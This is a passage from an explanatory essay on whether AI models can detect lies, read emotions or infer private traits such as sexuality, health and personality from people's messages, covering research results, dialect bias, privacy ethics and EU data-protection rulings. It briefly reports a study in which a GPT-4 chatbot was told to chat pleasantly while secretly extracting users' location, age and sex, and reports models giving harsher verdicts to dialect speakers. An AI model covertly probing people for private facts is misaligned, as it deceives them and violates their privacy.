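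Overall, judges were least accurate with silent video, at 50.5%. They did better with a written transcript, about as well as they did with sound. An assistant that has only the applicant's words therefore loses little by not seeing her face, but it may be at a disadvantage if it isn't familiar with her. In experiments that compared judges who had already seen something of the speaker with judges who hadn't, the first group was right 56% of the time and the second 52%.

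### Reading emotion from a face

The manager might instead upload the video and ask whether the applicant looked nervous or angry. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence that faces reveal such states. It found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30% of the time. People also scowl when concentrating or confused, and expressions in the same situation vary between cultures and individuals.

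Again, the chance that a scowling applicant is angry depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. If 10% of applicants are angry at some point in an interview, and 30% of the angry ones and 10% of the others scowl (only the 30% comes from research), then a scowling applicant has a 25% chance of being angry. A calm face is also weak evidence that an applicant isn't angry, because 70% of angry people don't scowl.

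Even a correct reading of someone's emotion doesn't show what caused it. An honest applicant may be afraid that nobody will believe her. Paul Ekman, the psychologist who argued that liars leak emotion through the face and body, warned against mistaking such fear for a sign of lying. He called this the Othello error, after the husband who took his wife's fear as proof of her guilt. The EU cited doubts about the science among its reasons for banning most emotion inference at work.

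One reply is that this research mostly concerns faces alone, whereas a modern model can analyze the words, the voice and the situation together. There is some evidence that facial expressions vary with the situation. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used neural networks to analyze 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that particular expressions tended to occur with particular kinds of event, and about 70% of this pattern held across 12 world regions.

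Barrett and colleagues could accept much of this, since they stress that the meaning of a facial movement depends on the situation. But the videos linked expressions to events, not to what people felt. A model told that a video shows a funeral can guess that the mourners are sad even if their faces are covered. To show that reading faces works, researchers would have to compare a model's answers with what people say they felt, and measure how much seeing the face improves those answers when the model is already given the context. The reply is plausible, but it doesn't justify an assistant telling the manager what the applicant was feeling.

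### Language models as lie detectors

*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies of whether context helps a model detect lies. The studies used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old Google model, and varied the kind of recording, the background information, the proportion of lies and the persona the model adopted.

When the recordings showed interrogations about cheating, the model judged that more than three-quarters of the interviewees were lying. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the studies, the model was right about 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, so it wrongly judged about 80% of the honest people to be lying. When people talked about their friends, the model instead judged 72% of the speakers truthful. It seems to have associated interrogations with lying and applied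 that to nearly everyone in them. Markowitz told Higley that the model was sensitive to context, but "that didn't make it better at spotting lies".

A tendency to accuse people of lying does the most harm when most of them are honest. In one set of interviews, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the proportion of liars was realistic. Human judges had scored over 70% on the same interviews.

Newer models have done little better. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested two models released in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and two older ones, GPT-4o and Llama 3. The 700 statements included denials of cheating, courtroom testimony, hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Each model judged them with and without a library of research papers on one of seven theories of deception, for 39,200 judgments in all. The models were right 54.5% of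 the time with the papers and 54.6% without them, about as accurate as people are.

The papers did change the verdicts. The models judged 88% of statements truthful when given material on truth-default theory, which holds that most communication is honest and that people normally believe what they are told. The figure was only 32% with material on the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details that others can check. A user's instructions might have a similar effect. If the manager asks the assistant to look for vague answers, it may judge the applicant less honest without being any better at detecting lies.

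Accuracy varies around these averages by model and by kind of statement, and more capable models have come out since. The evidence from classifiers, programs that researchers usually train on examples labelled as true or false, is more encouraging. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined the results of 3,653 classifiers and found an average accuracy of 74.4%.

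That is much better than 54%, but it would be hard to reproduce with a lodger's emails. About 42% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed were about producing fake reviews, and a program trained to detect fake hotel reviews may be useless for judging lodgers. After adjustment for other differences between the studies, classifiers were 81% accurate on unused parts of the dataset they were trained on and 76% accurate on a different dataset. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical methods. In datasets where nine statements in ten belonged to the same class, the average classifier was right 84% of the time, whereas always giving the more common answer would have been right 90% of the time.

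Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling of 70–75% under current research methods. One possible reason is that lies often leave too few traces in the text for even a cleverer reader to detect. Another is poor data. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and some relied on people's impressions of who was lying, which trains a program to copy human mistakes. Researchers would need better data to tell how much each reason contributes.

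The table applies these results to the manager's 20% suspicion. The last row assumes that a classifier is equally accurate on lies and truths.

| Who or what gives the verdict "lying" | Lies called lies | Truths called lies | A 20% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 47.6% | 38.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one study of interrogations | 85.8% | 80.5% | 21% |
| Average classifier | 74.4% | 25.6% | 42% |

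Even in the last case the applicant is more likely to be honest than not.

### What a verdict does to the person who asked for it

Most people are reluctant to call someone a liar, and an algorithm can weaken that reluctance. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus for a convincing lie. They used 1,536 of the statements to train and test a classifier, which was right 67% of the time. It caught 81% of the lies but also flagged 47% of the true statements as lies.

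Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each. They knew that half the statements were lies, earned £0.50 for a correct answer, and knew that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of 510:

- With no algorithm, 19% accused the writer of lying.
- When everyone received the algorithm's verdict, 30% did.
- When people could buy the verdict for £0.05, 32% did. Just under a third of the group bought it. Of those buyers, 85% made an accusation if the verdict was "lie" and 6% if it was "truth".
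- When people could ask for the verdict but never received it, 23% did.

The last group helps rule out the explanation that people who want a lie detector are simply more accusatory. Those who asked for a verdict and didn't get one made accusations 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who didn't ask, and the difference could have been due to chance. But people who received a verdict of "lie" were less likely to make an accusation if they hadn't asked for the verdict. Only 40% of them did.

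The buyers were reasonable to follow the algorithm. Half of the statements were lies, so its accusations were right 63% of the time. If only 20% had been lies, they would have been right 30% of the time. A manager who followed the algorithm as closely as the buyers did, with applicants who lied at that lower rate, would mostly accuse honest people.

People who ask an assistant "Is he lying?" resemble the buyers because they went looking for a verdict, but they pay nothing extra for it. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a free tool might attract more users who feel less committed to its advice. As evidence on the other side, *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) reports a study in which people trusted such systems less the more certain their accusations were. The effect may depend on whether the person wanted the accusation. A man who already suspects his partner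 may be easier to convince than a volunteer judging a stranger's weekend plans, but neither experiment tested people in his position.

### Checking what the person said

The evidence so far mostly concerns judgments made on the spot, from how people look, sound or phrase things. Outside the laboratory, people usually discover lies in other ways. Bond and DePaulo cite research in which people described how they had discovered a lie. Few mentioned the liar's behavior at the time. Discovery typically took days, weeks or months, and involved physical evidence or other people.

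It helps to separate a person's *manner*, such as a pause, a curt tone or a shaky voice, from the *content* of what they said. Content includes dates, names, reasons and claims that can be checked against other evidence. Structured methods for analyzing content and planning interviews do better than casual observation. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that these methods are around 70% accurate, but that they require either a conversation with the person or trained people to score a transcript.

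Loconte and colleagues calculate that looking only for checkable details gives an accuracy of about 60%. Actually checking those details helps more. Suppose the lodger names an employer, and the firm replies that it has never heard of him. Perhaps this would happen to 60 in 100 lodgers who had made up the job, and to 1 in 100 who hadn't, because of a clerical error. With these invented numbers, the likelihood ratio is 60, and a 20% suspicion that he made up the job rises to about 94%. The average observer's verdict would have raised it to 23.5%. A failed check is stronger evidence than nervousness because honest people rarely fail checks but often look nervous.

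An assistant is well suited to the first part of this work. It can read an hour of transcript, a CV and several emails, compare the dates and quote every passage that conflicts with another. The manager can check those passages, but couldn't check an impression that the applicant "sounds evasive". The assistant can also list the claims that a reference or document would settle. If a conflict involves money, the assistant may have to raise the possibility of fraud.

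But a contradiction doesn't prove a lie. The applicant gave two slightly different reasons for leaving her job, and both could be true, since people can leave a job over both low pay and a long commute. She may have misremembered, or the transcription software may have made an error. If her CV gives June as the month she left and the transcript gives March, the assistant can say without hedging that the dates don't match. If a letter from the employer confirms June, the assistant can add that the date in the transcript is wrong, but it still wouldn't know whether she meant to deceive anyone.

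The manager could find out more by asking her. Some interviewers ask an open question before they reveal what they already know, so that a liar can't fit the story to the evidence. An assistant could draft such a question for the manager, like "Could you take me through your last few months there?" An honest applicant loses nothing by answering it. If the dates still don't match, the manager can show her both documents and ask why.

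## Reading private traits from a person's writing

Text offers few clues that a writer is lying, but it may offer many about the writer's age or home town. An applicant who mentions that her school closed the year after she left reveals her approximate age to the manager, whether or not she means to. Lawyers call this *inferred data*, meaning information about a person that somebody worked out from other data, rather than information the person supplied or somebody observed directly.

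### Guessing facts about Reddit users

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested how well language models can infer private traits from a person's writing. They took 520 random Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, from forums where people were likely to mention personal details. The researchers read the profiles themselves and noted what they could tell about eight attributes of each user, then asked nine models to infer the same attributes.

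In one example, a commenter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commenter was in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this maneuver. GPT-4 performed best of the nine models tested, agreeing with the researchers' labels 85.5% of the time.

| Attribute | GPT-4 agreed with the label |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
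| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The researchers spent about 112 hours on the labelling. They estimated that the models were 240 times faster, which would cut the work to about half an hour, and 100 times cheaper. People could always pay someone to read through a stranger's old posts, but it was rarely worth the money.

The 85.5% overstates what a model could tell about an ordinary person. It covers only the 1,066 labels that the researchers felt at least "quite certain" about, out of a possible 4,160 (eight attributes for each of 520 people). For the other three-quarters, the researchers couldn't tell or weren't sure, and a model that answered anyway would mostly have been guessing. The labels were also guesses, since nobody asked the Reddit users. If the researchers and GPT-4 both assumed that a woman who wrote about engines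 was a man, the experiment would count GPT-4's answer as correct.

Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymizer that deleted locations, organizations, dates, ages and sums of money, but GPT-4 still identified the writer's location about 55% of the time. The anonymizer worked best when commenters had stated a fact outright. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest labels, but only from 78% to 64% on medium-difficulty ones, because the clues there were in slang and context. The models rarely refused to guess. Google's refused most often, at 10.7%, and many of those refusals may have been reactions to sensitive subjects such as domestic violence.

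### What newer tests add

Accuracy on this kind of test has hardly changed since 2023. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that got 86.7% on a set of artificial profiles with the same eight attributes, within two points of other strong methods. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ. One likely reason accuracy hasn't improved much is that many texts don't contain the answer. The newer system's main advance is tracing its guesses to particular posts. Removing those posts hurt its accuracy much more than removing the same number at random, which suggests that the cited posts were real evidence. A manager could check such a guess, and might notice that an age estimate of "about 45" is based on a remark about the applicant's older sister.

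*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) avoided the problem of guessed labels by having 1,057 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan state their own age group, gender and country. The researchers collected these users' chat histories and removed messages in which users described themselves outright. They then had Llama 3.3, an open model, guess all three traits from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group.

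The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model treated technical subjects as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American. It mistook half of the women for men and got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistanis. It didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Such guesses take some privacy from people who fit the stereotypes and misdescribe those who don't. Stronger models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a user who asks about one person can't tell whether the answer is right.

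### Personality from Likes, interviews and chats

Personality is harder to infer than a home town. Most of the research uses the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Researchers compare a program's ratings with people's own answers to a questionnaire.

The best-known early results came from Facebook Likes, the pages and products users had endorsed with a click. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel analyzed the Likes of about 58,000 Americans. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time, although few of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell found that a computer's personality ratings correlated at 0.56 with users' ratings of themselves, compared with 0.49 for ratings by the users' friends. (A correlation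 of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) The computer's ratings were more accurate than a work colleague's with about 10 Likes and more accurate than a spouse's with about 300.

The accuracy of personality ratings based on language varies with how researchers obtained the language. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes a program built on more than 3 million job interview transcripts. The program's ratings had an average correlation of 0.37 with the applicants' traits. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.44 when the chatbot asked questions designed to bring out personality, but only 0.22 in more natural conversation. Messages that users paste into an assistant are closer to natural conversation, because nobody wrote them to reveal personality.

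In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) trained a small language model to sort ChatGPT users into three classes for each personality trait, using 62,090 real chats from 668 users. The model beat random guessing in several cases but not all. For extraversion, its accuracy was 44% above the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. This is a relative gain, so if the baseline was one in three, the model was right about 48% of the time. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the best accuracy was 61% and that the model performed poorly on conscientiousness, probably the trait managers and landlords care about most.

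### Why a useful correlation says little about one person

Suppose a program's ratings have a correlation of 0.37 with conscientiousness, and it rates the applicant above 84% of the others. If ratings and traits both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of her true position is only the 64th percentile, and the manager can be 95% sure only that it lies between the 7th and 99th percentiles. If the program only classifies an applicant as above or below average, it will be right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

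The same correlation is useful to an advertiser. Out of a million people, the advertiser can pick the 500,000 whom the program rates as above average in extraversion. About 310,000 of them will actually be above average, compared with 250,000 in a random half. The advertiser gains 60,000 suitable viewers, and the 190,000 people the program misjudged only see an advertisement that doesn't suit them. The manager is judging one applicant, so the errors can't average out, and the applicant may lose the job because of one. Desmarais reports that the researchers who ran the ChatGPT study also consider the risk to individuals small and the risk at scale major, for example from political manipulation.

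The 88% for gay men is misleading in a similar way, because it applies only if half of the men are gay. If scores follow a bell curve, a model that accurate could correctly flag 80% of gay men while wrongly flagging 20% of straight men. If 50 men in 1,000 are gay, it will flag 40 of them and 190 of the other 950, so a man it flags has a 17% chance of being gay.

An assistant's answer can easily hide this uncertainty. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) had models read what a person said in an interview and score each of the five traits from 1.0 to 5.0 in half-point steps. The models' scores only weakly matched the speakers' own scores. But a user who asks for a number will usually get one, and "Conscientiousness: 3.5" looks like a measurement.

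More material does help. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* also mentions a project that interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person, which reproduced their answers with 85% accuracy. But those people had agreed to describe themselves at length, while the lodger has only sent four emails about a room.

### When dialect stands in for race

A person's grammar can affect how a model judges them, even when the meaning of what they write stays the same. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues studied African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules. They paired 2,019 tweets in the dialect with translations into standard American English, so "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". For each version, they asked models what a person who says this tends to be like, and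 measured how likely the models were to continue with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". Both versions had the same meaning and the prompts never mentioned race, so any difference in the models' responses had to come from the dialect.

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", but its strongest associations with the dialect were all negative. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. The strongest associations were with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and the weakest were with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist.

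In another test, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant of an unspecified crime based only on a single text the defendant had written. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 22.8% if it was in standard English. A remark about a bad dream has nothing to do with guilt, so a fair judge would have treated both groups alike. The dialect was only a proxy for race, like the request to pay in cash that only showed which community a lodger came from.

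Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and texts with added errors, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard English couldn't adequately explain the results. A fairer objection is that the trials were artificial. An assistant today would probably say that nobody should be convicted because of a tweet. But the same associations could affect ordinary answers, where nobody would notice them.

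Newer research still finds the bias. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) compared judgments related to housing, which is close to the homeowner's situation, across standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. It found covert bias connected with both race and the prestige of the variety. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when a model compares texts in different dialects side by side, as it would if a manager pasted in two applicants' answers and asked which was better. That study measured stereotypes, not real decisions, so the effect on applicants is still unclear.

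The problem may persist partly because developers have mostly trained models not to produce racist statements about named groups. Hofmann and colleagues found that training with human feedback improved models' explicit statements about African Americans but had no clear effect on how the models responded to the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that this training can even work against the dialect, because the programs that score a model's answers often rate standard English higher.

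The homeowner can run a rough version of the experiment by having the lodger's emails rewritten in standard English, pasting the two versions into separate conversations and comparing the advice. One comparison proves little, since assistants' answers vary anyway. It would be safer to give the assistant only a list of the facts the decision should depend on, such as the rent offered, the move-in date and the postponed call.

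### Which inferences people accept

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chat histories. For example, it might infer from a request for help with a sick note that the user feels under pressure at work. The participants judged 215 inferences and were, on average, more curious than upset. Most found at least one that made them uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because it was true and they wanted it kept private. They were fairly comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers and other companies' apps using them.

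The study is too narrow to show that people don't mind these inferences. Eighteen people who agree to let researchers analyze their chats are probably less worried about privacy than most. More importantly, they were judging inferences about themselves. They had chosen to talk to ChatGPT, might get better answers in return, and could see what the model had inferred and object to it. The lodger has none of these advantages, and the inference about him goes straight to someone who is deciding whether to house him. That seems closer to the uses the participants disliked.

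It would be more informative to show people what an assistant had inferred about them from messages that their friends or landlords pasted in. Mireshghallah and Li list such bystanders as the typical victims when a model infers private attributes. They reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that this risk and two others together received less than 8% of the attention.

### Whether an inference can violate privacy

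Philosophers disagree about whether inferring something about a person can violate their privacy if nobody spied, stole or lied to get the evidence. Mainz (2022) argues in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* that it can't. His "Inference Principle" holds that someone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Smith doesn't realize this means his kidneys are failing, and he wouldn't want Tom to know. Tom infers it, but he doesn't seem to have done anything wrong.

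Mainz argues that if every step was legitimate, the result must be too. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that a distribution of property is just if it came about through just steps. Mainz also relies on Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that you can violate someone's privacy by looking at them or listening to them, but not simply by knowing something about them.

Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson think that people give up their privacy only over what they intend to make public. They imagine an actress, Annabel, who posts her DNA online to support medical research. She doesn't realize that experts can tell from it that she has a rare disorder, which she has kept secret. A researcher works it out and tells the newspapers. Most people would say that he has wronged her, but that may be mainly because he publicized her condition. So Rumbold and Wilson also imagine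 that Sherlock Holmes chats with Annabel at a party, deduces her condition from her stories, and tells nobody. They accept that he infringes her privacy if he knows she is hiding something and tries to find out what it is.

Mainz thinks this is too demanding. Suppose Tim knows that owners of a certain pickup truck nearly always vote Republican, and he can't help drawing the conclusion. If his neighbor wants to keep his politics private but loves talking about his truck, Tim would apparently have to avoid listening. This is a good objection to a duty not to notice things, but it is weaker against a duty not to look for them, which is the relevant duty when someone pastes in a person's messages and types a question.

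Mainz also argues that people can waive a right without intending to, and adds that we sometimes think they should have been more careful about what they revealed. But most of us can't tell what our messages give away. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 Americans which attributes a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only slightly better than chance. When they rewrote a text to hide an attribute, they succeeded 28% of the time. It therefore seems unfair to treat sending a message as consent to whatever a model can find in it.

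The principle also has limits. Mainz assumes that the inference is correct, and he allows that someone might use a legitimate inference wrongfully. He also suggests that the principle doesn't cover information obtained by deception, such as asking innocent questions to work out a secret. Models can also get information this way. Staab and colleagues told a GPT-4 chatbot to chat pleasantly with simulated users while secretly finding out their location, age and sex. The simulated users had instructions not to reveal these things, but the chatbot still guessed right 59% of the time.

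### Asking whether a colleague is gay or ill

Suppose a user pastes in six months of a colleague's work messages and asks, "Is he gay?" He has never mentioned his sexual orientation. If the user knows that he prefers to keep it private, Rumbold and Wilson would say that she infringes his privacy by trying to find out. Mainz would let her draw her own conclusions from messages he sent her.

It's less clear that Mainz would let her use an assistant. In his example, Smith gives up his privacy with regard to Tom, but not everyone Tom might tell. Similarly, the colleague wrote to the user, not to an AI company. Mainz concedes that Facebook may have obtained data illegitimately when it collected contact details from users' phones without asking the people listed there, in which case inferences from that data would be illegitimate too. Pasting a colleague's messages into an assistant is at least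 somewhat similar, though few people would say that showing a friend a message is always a violation.

The assistant can decide what to do without settling the dispute, because its guess would be unreliable. Even the Facebook model would be wrong about most of the men it flagged, and work messages probably reveal less than years of Likes. Guessing could expose something he has chosen not to share at work or, if the guess is wrong, start a rumor. The user hardly needs the answer either. If she wants to ask him out, she can suggest a drink, and he can say no. So the assistant should tell her that it can't know this from his messages and that sharing it is up to him. If he has written about his husband, the assistant can point that out, since he said it himself.

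Illness is different because a kind colleague might find it useful to know about, and there is some evidence that models can infer it. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, simulated 240 conversations between a chatbot and people who had been feeling low. A separate model then inferred facts about each person. When it made a guess, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about the person's mental health. But these conversations were about mental health, and messages about a quarterly budget would reveal much less.

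The user can help a colleague without a diagnosis. The assistant might say that the colleague has mentioned being exhausted four times this month and has moved two meetings, and suggest asking how he is or offering to take his Thursday shift. Either would be kind whether he is ill, has a new baby or is sleeping badly. If the user is his boss and deciding whom to promote, the assistant should not speculate about his health at all. EU law gives extra protection to data about health and sexual orientation.

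A guess about illness may also outlast the conversation. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's memory feature turned users' passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses and saved over 95% of its entries without an explicit request. The study covered what users said about their own health, but such a feature might also turn a colleague's headaches into a lasting diagnosis.

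Emergencies are an exception. If the writer's messages suddenly turn into jumbled words, the assistant should say that this can be a sign of a stroke and tell the user to get him help immediately. He would almost certainly want someone to make that inference.

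## Inferred data in European and Californian law

A man known in court papers as OT ran an environmental organization in Lithuania that received public money. Lithuanian law required people in such jobs to declare their private interests, including the name of any spouse or partner, and the state's ethics commission published the declarations online. OT never filed one, and in 2018 the commission found that he had broken the law. He challenged the finding in court, arguing in part that publication would invade his privacy and that of anyone he had to mention.

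The Lithuanian judges noticed that a declaration could reveal that somebody lived with a partner of the same sex. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives stricter protection to *special category data*, which include data on health, beliefs, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. A partner's name isn't on that list, but people can often work out someone's sexual orientation from it. The judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, whether the stricter protection applied in such cases. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), which lawyers usually call *OT*, the court ruled that it did.

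Article 9 of the GDPR restricts data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. A fact can reveal something indirectly, through deduction, whereas "concerning" suggests a closer link. Read literally, the article would cover a fact that let somebody deduce a man's politics, but not one that let them deduce he was gay. The Court rejected this reading because the GDPR defines data concerning health as data that "reveal" something about a person's health, and because the stricter rules are meant to prevent especially serious intrusions into private life. It also held that publishing partners' names online went further than was needed to fight corruption.

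The ruling could cover an enormous amount of information, since a surname may suggest ethnic origin and a lunch order may suggest religion. *Special category data by inference*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, called the interpretation very broad. Before the case was decided, the legal scholar Sandra Wachter had written in *Data protection in the age of Big Data* that "everything is potentially sensitive data, we just do not know it yet." She was criticizing an earlier ruling that treated data as sensitive only if somebody intended to infer something sensitive from it and it was a reliable basis for the inference. Neither condition matters much to the person concerned. If a program wrongly classifies someone as a woman and they suffer discrimination as a result, the error does not reduce the harm.

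The Court of Justice has since reached similar conclusions. In a 2023 case about Meta's collection of browsing data, it held that the restriction applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company meant to obtain it. In 2024 it held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though the customer might be buying for somebody else.

If a user pastes in a colleague's messages and the assistant guesses that he is gay, the guess is special category data even if it is wrong. The company running the assistant needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, such as that the colleague explicitly consented or clearly made the fact public himself. The user can't consent for him. Another exception covers protecting someone's life when they can't consent, which would fit the writer whose jumbled messages suggest a stroke.

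### Whether an opinion about someone is personal data

"Unreliable" isn't on the list of special categories, so the lodger has to rely on the ordinary rules. They apply only to *personal data*, which EU law defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The Court needed several cases to decide whether this includes other people's opinions of someone.

Immigrants who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands asked to see a document called the "Minute". Panopticon's *Personal Data in the CJEU* explains that a case officer used it to set out the reasons for a draft decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled mostly against the immigrants in *Joined Cases C‑141/12 and C‑372/12* (2014), known as *YS*. According to EU Law Radar, the Court held that the applicant's details in the Minute were personal data but the legal analysis was not. The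 authorities could therefore supply an intelligible summary of the details and withhold the document itself.

The Court reasoned that an applicant can check a date of birth and have it corrected, but can't check a legal analysis in the same way. In its view, the applicants really wanted access to government documents, which is a different right. Peers (2014), a specialist in EU law, found this unconvincing because nothing in the text of the legislation suggested the distinction.

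Three years later, in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union took a more generous view. Nowak was a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed the same open-book examination four times. He asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held on him, and it sent 17 documents but withheld his examination script. The Irish data protection authority dismissed his complaint without an investigation.

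The Court held that personal data include opinions and assessments that "relate" to a person through their content, purpose or effect. The examiner's comments related to Nowak in all three ways. They described how well he had done, the examiner wrote them to evaluate him, and they could affect whether he entered the profession. The Court accepted that the same comments could also be personal data about the examiner.

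*YS* and *Nowak* are hard to reconcile. In *YS* the Court held that the legal analysis was not personal data, partly because a right to correct it would make little sense. In *Nowak* it held that whether something is personal data can't depend on the consequences of classifying it that way, yet it cited *YS* as a contrast and didn't overrule it. The most sensible way to reconcile them is by subject, since a legal analysis is largely about what the law requires and an examiner's comment is about what a candidate can do.

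On that reading, an assistant's answer about the lodger can contain both. An explanation of how much notice a homeowner must give resembles the analysis in *YS*. Calling him "probably unreliable" is much closer to the examiner's comments, because it assesses him, the homeowner asked for it in order to evaluate him, and he may lose the room as a result. A trait attributed to him in this way is therefore very likely to be his personal data.

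*EDPS v SRB*, a ruling of September 2025, deals with the person who holds the opinion. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that handles failing banks, had asked the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without first telling the writers. The Court held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to its author because it expresses the author's thinking, so nobody has to examine the opinion's content, purpose or effect to establish the link.

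If the homeowner types "he seems unreliable", the sentence is the homeowner's personal data under *SRB* and the lodger's under *Nowak*. If the assistant writes it instead, the sentence arguably expresses no person's thinking, so the lodger may be the only person it relates to.

IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* describes the ruling as also confirming that coded data can be personal data, depending on the circumstances. Much depends on whether the recipient could realistically identify the people. A manager who changes the applicant's name to "Candidate 3" before pasting in the transcript may put it outside the AI company's legal duties, if nothing else in it identifies her. But the manager's firm still knows who she is, and removing her name doesn't free it from the duty to tell her who will receive her data, because the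 Court judged that duty from the sender's point of view.

### What an applicant can do about an unfavorable note

Suppose the manager writes "She seemed evasive" in the interview notes, and the applicant asks the firm for her data. *Nowak* was decided under an older law, but the GDPR kept the same definition of personal data and similar rights, so the ruling is a fair guide to what she could achieve.

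| Right | What the applicant can do |
|---|---|
| Access | Get a copy of the note, as long as this doesn't harm other people's rights |
| Correction | Have the firm correct a mix-up, such as a note about another applicant filed under her name |
| Erasure | Ask the firm to delete the note once the hiring is over and nobody can still challenge the result |
| Objection | Object to uses outside the hiring process, such as sending the note to another firm |

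A person can't use the right of correction to turn an unfavorable opinion into a favorable one. The Court observed that Nowak, an exam candidate, couldn't use it to "correct" his wrong answers after the examination, because accuracy depends on the purpose of collecting the data. His script was meant to show what he knew that day, and his mistakes were part of that. An examiner's comment would be inaccurate if it didn't record what the examiner thought, but not merely because the examiner was too harsh.

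The GDPR also lets people complete incomplete data by adding a statement. If she left her job over both the low pay and the long commute, she could ask the firm to record that next to "evasive". The judgment would stay in the file, but the next person to read it would also see her explanation.

*Nowak* is hard to apply to an assistant's assessment of a person. A human interviewer can confirm that "evasive" is what she thought, but it is unclear what an assistant's "evasive" would have to match to be accurate. A court might instead ask whether the assistant used the right facts. The person assessed could then have a misreading of the transcript corrected, but probably not a foolish conclusion drawn from an accurate reading.

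### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018) examine that gap in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. They argue that European law gives people a good deal of control over what information others collect about them but very little over how others evaluate it. They call inferences "economy class" personal data, because the rights to see, correct and delete them are weaker in practice and often give way to a company's interests. Someone who wants to challenge an evaluation usually has to rely on another law, such as discrimination or employment law.

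They propose a new right covering "high-risk inferences" drawn by large-scale data analysis. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages a reputation. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and somebody uses it for an important decision. Before making such inferences, an organization would have to justify three things. Imagine a letting agency that wants a program to rate would-be lodgers from their emails:

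- Why are these data an acceptable basis for the inference? Emails about the room might be, while messages to a former partner probably wouldn't be.
- Why is the inference relevant to the purpose? Whether someone will pay the rent is relevant to letting a room, but whether he is introverted isn't.
- Are the data and the method accurate and statistically reliable?

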